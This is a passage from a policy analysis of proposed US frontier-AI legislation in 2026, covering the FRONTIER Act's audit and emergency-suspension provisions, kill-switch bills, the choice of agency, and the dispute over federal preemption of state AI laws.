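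The main advantage of a duty of care is that it doesn't go out of date. If a better safety test appears in 2028, a company that ignores it may be acting unreasonably, even if Congress hasn't amended the law. The duty also falls on the people who know most about the model.

The weakness of a "reasonable care" standard is that nobody can be sure in advance what "reasonable" means. Courts usually work this out after an injury, over several years and many cases. That is tolerable for faulty brakes but much less so for a disaster that might happen only once. The uncertainty could also lead cautious companies to overspend on lawyers and reckless ones to bet that nothing will go wrong.

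Disclosure is easier to enforce because an official can check whether a report exists and whether it is accurate. But a company could still publish a weak plan and follow it. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, so a president who dislikes regulation could get weak minimums without asking Congress to change the law.

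The bill also sets a standard for the biggest developers' safety measures, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths, could pass if it is also expected to speed up medical research enough to save 500 people. The people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit, though an economist might still find the test sensible. An auditor hired to inspect safety measures would also have to estimate what a model is worth to medicine and the whole economy.

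The July bill also has no section protecting whistleblowers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed this protection among the June draft's main requirements, alongside transparency and auditing. Its absence weakens a law built on disclosure, because employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company's report leaves something out.

### Self-assessment, private audits or government tests

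Every proposal that requires serious testing has to specify who does it. Self-assessment is fast, and the developer's own engineers know the model best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies in the middle and top tiers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Top-tier companies would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for a softer version first. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about the findings, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on that response.

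The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes this model, argues that legislators can't write perfect technical rules for a technology that changes so quickly. It prefers competing verifiers who improve their methods and lose their licenses if their work fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no private market for such checks exists yet, so government has to do the testing first. It would transfer the work to private companies only gradually and with government approval.

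ARI has the better argument for the first few years. The FRONTIER Act's timetable partly reflects the problem, because the top-tier assessments start only after the government has licensed a verifier with room for new clients. Developers then have up to a year to hire one. If officials took the full 180 days to issue the rules and licensed a verifier the next day, the deadline would still be about 18 months after the law passed. If no verifier qualified, the deadline would never take effect. The June draft set a fixed deadline of one year, which was stricter but might have been impossible to meet.

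Illinois has become the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. Demand for these audits will give some firms a reason to learn how to do them, and may help create a market for them.

A developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to keep the developer happy. The bill limits this incentive with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license, and the government could order extra assessments. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Few firms would take the work without this protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But it means that Fathom's promise that verifiers will be "accountable for real-world outcomes" depends mostly on one official's willingness to revoke licenses.

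### Which agency, and whether it has the staff

Government testing avoids the problem of paid auditors, but the government lacks enough staff to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools.

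Removing the deadline would create the opposite problem: a short-staffed agency could accidentally delay the whole industry. Drafters have to decide what happens when the testers are late, and only more funding would satisfy both sides. The work may still be manageable. The institute counted roughly five frontier labs and thought that, with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing.

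The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, about ten times its recent budget, and lifted a cap of 15 on certain expert hires. But it also gave the center 27 duties, ranging from licensing auditors to detecting synthetic images and listing occupations that need AI training, so a large share of the money would have gone to other work. One clause barred governments from using information shared with CAISI to regulate the company concerned, while another required CAISI to refer audit findings to the attorney general for enforcement. A defense lawyer could have used this conflict to challenge enforcement.

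The FRONTIER Act makes the under secretary responsible for writing the rules, licensing verifiers and reading incident reports, and doesn't mention CAISI. It authorizes no new appropriation. Large developers would pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of running the register of developers. Congress could fund the office in a separate spending bill, but until it did, the under secretary would have to borrow staff.

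Sponsors disagree about which agency should be in charge. The Commerce Department already has CAISI and regular contact with the companies, but it also exists to promote American business. Homeland Security, which the AI Kill Switch Act would put in charge, is used to emergencies but not to evaluating models in detail. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have long experience with classified weapons research. S. 5616, a Senate bill in the previous Congress, would have created a separate Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A new body could concentrate on one job, but it would take years to staff, and several committees would fight over it.

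### Ordering corrections and blocking releases

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* calls this provision unique.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the danger continues. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

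This design is meant to allow fast action. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose six weeks of sales to a mistaken order. Anthropic's draft would instead require Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a model. That would better protect developers from error and political pressure, but it would add a step when hours may matter.

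In return, the FRONTIER Act would protect companies by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Presidents now have other ways to pressure developers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* mentions recent White House clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models over security. Under the bill, a developer could sue over such a clampdown if officials justified it by an imminent catastrophe and skipped the procedure.

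The bill is weakest when an audit has found problems but there is not yet an emergency. If a verifier finds a top-tier company's safety measures inadequate, the company must answer in writing and publish a redacted report. The attorney general could make the company follow its own framework, but the bill doesn't directly require it to adopt the verifier's recommendations, though the regulations might. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early rather than wait for an imminent catastrophe. A power to order specific corrections would allow this and would disrupt a company's business less than a suspension would.

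The AI Kill Switch Act is simpler. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to do fairly little day to day, but the switch would work only on computers the developer controls, so it couldn't stop copies that others run after a model's weights are stolen or published.

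The Senate negotiators considered letting the government block certain models and letting companies challenge the decision in federal court. Sanders and Casar would go much further. Their proposed department would have to approve covered models before deployment, and some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

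The proposed permanent ban covers superintelligence, defined partly as a system that could plan and carry out actions that destroy humanity or remove human control. If nobody can control such a system, an audit after it is built comes too late. Casar argues on these grounds in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that slowing down is not enough. The practical objection is that a regulator would need to recognize a superintelligence before it exists, using tests that nobody has agreed on. The proposed pause would last until a new review process works, so its length would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department responsible for it and the department hired staff.

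Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed an approach closer to banking law. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework is not yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company".

### Which choices gain or lose sponsors

LegiScan lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's narrow coverage seems to have helped attract the Republican sponsors, judging by Franklin's comments.

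Emergency powers have been surprisingly easy to agree on. They appear in the FRONTIER Act and in the kill switch bill, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced together. The Senate's Republican leaders were at least willing to discuss blocking a release. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. It probably helps that a member of Congress can support such a power without requiring much of any company this year.

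Routine testing is more contentious. Stan reported that the main dispute in the Senate talks was who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Testing costs money, delays releases and gives outsiders access to the company's most valuable secrets. But not all Republicans oppose it, as Hawley's bill shows.

The July incident at OpenAI pushed the FRONTIER Act towards stricter rules. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add provisions on keeping models contained. ARI also called for changes to the bill in its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

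Trahan's revision partly meets these requirements. It would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next models largely without people, and would let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, has not endorsed the package, and it isn't clear which changes he objects to. If he objects to the preemption clause, Trahan might win him back without giving up any of the new audits. If he objects to the audits, she will have to choose between them and his support, and Franklin and Houchin, the other two Republicans, will have to decide whether to stay.

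## Whether federal law should override state law

Most major attempts at a federal AI law since 2025 have included preemption of state laws, and this has helped defeat several of them. Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. But the only binding safety rules for frontier developers in the United States come from the states, and many lawmakers refuse to give those up for a weaker federal law or no federal law at all.

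### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Express preemption is when Congress states in a statute which state laws it overrides. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples. Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services when it deregulated the industry, and the Clean Air Act largely stops states from regulating emissions from new cars unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver.

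Courts can also find implied preemption where a federal statute doesn't mention state law. They do so if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. Judges have to infer what Congress wanted, so the result is harder to predict.

Both kinds of preemption require some federal law for the state law to conflict with, and there is very little federal law on AI. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC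 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose a developer learns in March 2027 that it has lost control of a frontier model. A federal law gives it 15 days to report this, as the June 2026 draft would have done, but New York gives it 72 hours, according to FPF. The developer must still meet New York's deadline unless the federal law overrides it.

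| Type of federal law | Federal report due | New York report due |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption clause | March 16 | Probably March 4 |
| Floor | March 16 | March 4 |
| Ceiling | March 16 | None |
| Ceiling that state officials can enforce | March 16 | None, but New York's attorney general can receive the federal report and sue if it is late |
| Moratorium on state laws, with no federal duties | None | None |

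The answer in the first row is "probably" because of implied preemption. The company can obey both laws by reporting to New York on Thursday and to Washington later, but it could argue that Congress chose 15 days so that engineers could investigate first, and that New York's deadline defeats this purpose. A floor clause would settle the argument in New York's favor.

If federal law sets only a floor, which states can exceed, the strictest state's reporting deadline tends to become the national one in practice, because a company that has already reported to New York gains little by delaying its report to the federal government. Companies therefore see a floor as only a small improvement on the present system.

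The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would match New York's and Illinois's. The dispute would return if a state chose 24 hours.

### The two failures of 2025

The first big attempt at preemption came in spring 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to their budget bill. FPF explains that it would have covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use. The moratorium, which was close to the approach in the last row of the table, contained no federal safety rules to replace the ones it would have blocked.

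Republicans chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. But any senator can object to "extraneous" provisions, those that have little to do with the budget, and keeping such a provision takes 60 votes. A ban on state regulation looked extraneous. Ted Cruz tried to get around this and to soften the measure, according to the Cato Institute. The compromises included tying the ban to certain federal funds and shortening it to five years.

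Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then moved to strike the provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass children's safety and privacy laws before it blocked state laws on the same subjects. She doubted that Congress would do so, because it had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology".

Opposition to preemption was less complete than the vote makes it look. The Senate almost unanimously rejected a long ban that offered nothing in return, but Blackburn herself released a draft in March 2026 that would override some state AI laws.

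Trump tried again that November, writing that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). He asked Republicans to put it in the annual defense bill or pass it separately. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the party was considering using the defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

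Putting preemption in a defense bill avoids the rule on extraneous matter, but the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats have to support it. Some Republicans also opposed the idea. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas argued that states had to protect consumers while there were no federal rules.

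Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

By March 2026, the White House and House Republican leaders were planning to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, hoping to attract Democrats (PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). This plan addressed Blackburn's objection better, but Congress has not passed a preemption law this way either.

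### Order 14365 and the courts

After the attempt to add preemption to the defense bill failed, Trump signed Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which used lawsuits and money to pressure states. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo said the task force could sue over a state law if it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, if existing federal regulations override it, or if it is otherwise illegal.

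The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. The money comes from the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program. Broadband Breakfast reports that the restriction covers "non-deployment" funds, which states can use for purposes other than building networks.

The condition doesn't preempt state law, because a state could keep its AI law and give up the money. States might challenge the condition in court, since Congress did not make the grants depend on AI policy when it created the program. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to stop agencies from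 spending federal money to carry out the order (Broadband Breakfast, *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, 2026).

The first major court fight was over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which told developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and healthcare. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law interfered with free speech and regulated conduct far outside Colorado. The Justice Department argued that it violated equal protection because it penalized unintended discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity.

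Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court never had to decide, because on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have influenced Colorado's legislature, though businesses had also objected to the original law.

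The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. xAI sued on July 27, days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department later filed in support of the company (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. xAI has appealed.

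Nearly a year after the order, neither case has produced a ruling that federal law overrides a state's AI law, and neither concerned catastrophic risk. A case against a frontier safety law might go differently. Companies could argue that requiring them to publish a safety plan is compelled speech, or that one state should not set rules for models that people use everywhere. But the "existing federal regulations" argument would be especially weak, because no federal regulation requires frontier developers to do anything comparable to what such a law requires.

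The White House has had more success with informal pressure. In February it wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill, which it considered "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

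### Three subjects the White House would close to states

The March 2026 recommendations were the administration's clearest statement of what it wants Congress to preempt. The White House would stop states from doing three things:

- regulating AI development
- unduly burdening people's use of AI for something that would be lawful without AI
- penalizing developers when a third party breaks the law with their models

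States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. They could also decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, found these categories broad and unclear. It asked whether the first would stop states from setting special rules for AI that screens job applicants, since employers may lawfully reject applicants when no AI is involved. It also asked whether the second would block rules that require AI systems to refuse harmful requests.

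The first category matters most for frontier safety because it would remove the state laws on how companies test models and manage their risks. The third could matter after a disaster. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the state could prosecute the criminal but might not be able to penalize a developer that had ignored warnings. CSET suspected that the administration would prefer Congress to ban state action and then take none of its own.

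Blackburn's draft, released two days earlier, would instead override state AI laws only where they conflict with the bill, and it would put a duty of care on developers. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* praised the White House plan and called Blackburn's a "regulate-first" bill. Republicans who agree on a national standard can therefore still disagree about what should be in it.

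### The June draft's three-year freeze

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made the first serious proposal to override state laws in exchange for federal safety duties. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Development included training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still have regulated how people used it afterwards.

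The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning it would move similar duties into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. The office named only two other laws that the draft would displace: a California law on publishing summaries of training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video.

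Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the true list was much longer. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to work out its meaning. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover almost any law that mentions AI. But courts would probably look at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California could not get around a federal limit on state regulation of slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat.

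By the same logic, a state couldn't save a rule on training by calling it a rule on chatbots. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override chatbot laws that companies can obey only by changing how they train a model. If that is right, Trahan and Obernolte had antagonized child-safety groups without offering them anything in return.

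Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO labor federation criticized the draft's preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

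### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks reworking their bill, partly to narrow how much state law it would override, according to Capitol Releases. The version they introduced in the U.S. House would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would not override state laws on minors, general laws that don't target AI developers, or most rules for companies and people that use AI.

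This is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules only on subjects where it creates federal ones. A state could apparently still put a duty of care on developers or protect their whistleblowers, because neither is among the three areas. But the clause still has several problems:

- **The word "new" is unclear.** It could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, or duties that a state adopts after the bill passes. The second reading would leave existing state laws alone, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives those laws as examples of what the clause is aimed at.
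- **State duties could end before federal ones begin.** The bill sets no later start date for preemption, while companies would have at least a year to publish a federal safety framework. If the clause covers existing laws, there could be months when no American law required companies to have one.
- **It bars some reporting that the bill doesn't require.** A state could not make developers report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", such as a safeguard against weapons questions that stops working. The federal list of reportable incidents doesn't include such failures unless they lead to something worse.
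- **It has no expiry date.** The June draft's broader ban would have ended after three years.

Drafters could fix the first three problems without changing the basic bargain. For example, they could delay preemption on each subject until the matching federal duty takes effect. The missing expiry date is a more political problem, because companies gain much more from a permanent rule than from a temporary one, and states lose more.

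Trahan's November plan to turn the clause into a floor would solve most of the problems above, but courts would need a way to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. For example, a state law might have a 24-hour reporting deadline but weaker audits. A court could compare the two laws one provision at a time or as a whole. Trahan has not released the full text, so it isn't clear which she intends.

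Obernolte has not agreed to the revision. He backed the 2025 moratorium and, according to Bullock, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption. Accepting a floor would mean giving up much of what he wanted from the deal.

### Why a trade is difficult

In theory, companies could accept federal audits and penalties in return for a single set of rules, while Democrats could give up some state laws in return for national duties backed by more money and staff. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise of this kind.

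Each side sees the other's main demand as a reason to vote no. A Republican who dislikes regulation may accept safety duties only because they come with uniform national rules. A federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, would keep the duties but lose most of that uniformity. A federal ceiling blocks stricter state rules. A Democrat from California or New York who votes for one would be cancelling a law that the state's own legislature passed, in exchange for a federal law that a hostile administration might barely enforce.

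Timing makes this worse because preemption can take effect immediately, while federal protection depends on regulations that officials have yet to write. Congress also rarely updates technology laws. Bullock fears that a broad ceiling would lock in rules designed for the models of 2026, and that the biggest loss would be the stronger laws states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

Supporters of preemption have a similar worry about a federal floor. A company that accepted federal audits today could face a stricter audit law in California next year and another in New York the year after. It would have used up its bargaining power without getting a stable set of rules.

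Some people in the debate don't fully take either side. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told a December 1 panel that the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." Alan Butler of EPIC said on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts, Keith reported. If the federal standard were strong enough, few states might bother to exceed it, and both men could get most of what they want. But the industry would probably resist a standard that strong.

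### What do differing state rules cost?

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this (94%) is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth based on the group's own assumptions, and is a poor measure of what companies spend on compliance.

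The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on subjects from insurance to stalking with robots. Very few deal with catastrophic risk, so the estimate is poor evidence for preempting frontier safety laws.

Schruers gave a more concrete example of conflicting state demands. Some online safety laws require services to check users' ages, while others limit the personal information services could use to do so. He also expects states to define AI products differently, and thinks small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance costs too much. These are real problems, but the frontier laws mostly avoid them by covering only companies that train very large models and placing the heaviest duties on those with large revenues.

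The three state frontier laws also impose similar duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to FPF. California gives companies 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, so a developer could meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It would still have to deal with several state offices and Illinois's separate audit requirement, but this is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

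The cost of compliance could rise as more states pass laws. A developer can meet the shortest of ten deadlines fairly easily, but it can't train ten versions of a model to suit ten different design standards. The argument for uniformity is therefore stronger for design rules than for disclosure rules, though state laws on frontier models have so far mostly required disclosure.

### What would Congress be giving up?

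The main argument against a ceiling is that federal law has no equivalent to the state laws it would override. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, developers would now be covered only by voluntary federal agreements and general laws such as those on fraud, and no American law would require them to publish a safety plan.

Existing state laws are not very demanding, though. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices, and that California has no realistic way to make the company disclose more. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors. A federal department could set minimum standards and license the auditors, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

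This makes a good federal law better than the state laws it would replace. But this alone is not a reason to stop states from passing new laws. State laws also offer protection if federal officials write weak rules, and the June draft copied some of its wording from California. If states had been unable to legislate in 2025, Trahan and Obernolte would have had less to copy, and companies would have had less reason to negotiate.

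### Does delay make preemption harder?

Jung said at a May 2026 event that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Each new state law gives more legislators and advocacy groups something to defend. Connecticut passed a broad AI law that month, and its governor signed it even though CCIA asked for a veto.

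The November elections will probably add to this. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats in Washington can therefore wait for state laws to accumulate, while companies have more reason to settle soon.

Delay seems to have weakened the preemption side, judging by the successive bills. The offer to the states went from a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no safety duties, to a three-year ban with audits, to a ban limited to three subjects, and finally to a federal minimum that states could exceed. The election results and the discovery of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model may also have contributed, so the shift can't be attributed to state laws alone.

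But delay seems to hurt the chances of broad preemption most, and it could make a narrow agreement easier. As states add requirements, uniform rules become more valuable to companies, which may then accept stricter federal duties to get them. And when states copy each other, as California, New York and Illinois largely did, Congress has an obvious text to adopt.

### Possible settlements

The table lists the main compromises and where people stood on them as of early December 2026. Several of these positions are about a particular bill, so they could change if its wording changes.

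| Settlement | Who has proposed or accepted it | Who has refused or held back |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope: override only state rules on subjects the federal law covers | Obernolte and Trahan in July; Bullock in principle | Trahan has since moved to a floor |
| Sunset: preemption ends after a set period | Obernolte and Trahan in June, for three years | Fiefia and the other state lawmakers who signed the June letter; leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission |
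| Floor: stricter state laws survive | Trahan in November; Public Citizen | Obernolte has not agreed; the White House wants states out of AI development |
| Conflict only: override state laws that clash with federal law | Blackburn in March; Butler, if the federal law is strong | The White House wants broader preemption |
| State enforcement of federal rules | Obernolte and Trahan in both texts | No clear refusal, but many critics want states to keep their own laws too |

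Some opponents of broad preemption support a narrower version. Fiefia, for example, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He still plans to bring back his own frontier bill in Utah, which suggests he won't wait for Congress.

The benefit of a sunset clause is harder to judge. Trahan's office argued that a three-year limit would force Congress to stay involved. Fiefia considers three years "a lifetime in AI", since states would be unable to respond to new risks in the meantime. Companies may also dislike a sunset, because the patchwork of state laws could return just as they finish adapting to the federal rules. If a later Congress kept extending the ban, the limit would do little to protect states.

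Letting states enforce the federal rules looks like the easiest part to agree on. It keeps a single set of rules, and states could still hold companies to them if the US attorney general lost interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, participating state attorneys general could also receive incident reports.

Under the bill, if the US attorney general sues a company first, no state may start its own case over the same violation while the federal one is pending. If a state sues first, a federal lawsuit over the same violation puts the state's case on hold. An administration friendly to the company could file a mild case and settle it for a small sum, and a binding settlement might leave the state with nothing to pursue. Letting states continue with their own cases would be a stronger safeguard, but it would risk punishing a company twice.

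The July version of the Obernolte-Trahan bill narrowed the June draft's overly broad scope but dropped its expiry date, so no version has combined the two. A ceiling could cover only the three subjects, start only when the federal duties do, and end after a few years. That would give companies temporary uniformity on the rules that affect them most, and it would be a reasonable fallback if Obernolte rejects the floor. However, Democrats will soon control both chambers and may see little reason to offer him that much.

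## Party divisions, public alarm and competition with China

Members of Congress who agree that advanced AI is dangerous are divided over more than preemption. On September 29, 2026, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger.

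Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He wanted independent judges to have a role and any federal standard to deal with state laws too.

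Warner could have been right about his colleagues and still have been short of votes. In a hypothetical Senate, 25 members want a pause or government approval of every advanced model, and 30 want audits and incident reports but would keep stricter state laws. Another 30 would accept audits and reports only if they replaced state laws, and 15 want no law. Although 85 members want to act, an audit bill that keeps state laws would get at most 55 of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and only if all 25 members of the first group settled for less than they wanted.

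### Republicans

House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued against quick legislation and for letting AI companies set the pace. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said on September 15, as quoted in WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Two days earlier he had rejected an emergency session of Congress, just after Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session devoted to AI.

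Josh Hawley of Missouri wants much more than Johnson does. He used a Senate subcommittee on disaster management to investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and he wrote in *The Washington Post* that the government should require models to be tested before deployment. A subcommittee chairman can open an investigation without persuading party leaders, which partly explains why Hawley's inquiry moved faster than his bills.

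The positions of other Republicans with power over a bill are less clear. Brett Guthrie chairs Energy and Commerce, the lead House committee for the FRONTIER Act. In October he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" and partly endorsed the act, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Guthrie could have scheduled a markup, so his statements are weaker evidence of support than they would be from a member without that power. Thom Tillis of North Carolina preferred to start with rules that companies thought they could follow, perhaps with a certification scheme.

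Some of the strongest Republican support for restrictions comes from outside Congress. Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, and Bernie Sanders spoke separately at the same Washington event in September, and both called for limits on AI. Their agreement makes the issue look less partisan, but Bannon has no vote in the Senate, and agreeing on the need for limits doesn't determine what a bill would require.

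### Democrats

Democrats are more willing to regulate, but they disagree about how much. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe several factions. Some Democrats want to start with disclosure rules that states already have. Others favor independent audits and tighter controls on chip exports. Business-friendly members would rather pace AI development than ban any of it, while progressives around Sanders support moratoriums and worker protections. One party insider told them there was no plan, only factions fighting each other.

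Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts but doesn't mention preemption. In the House, Ro Khanna of California wants a new agency like those that oversee nuclear power and aviation. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs disliked the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause, and Hashim and Irwin report that party leaders also resented Lori Trahan for proposing it without them.

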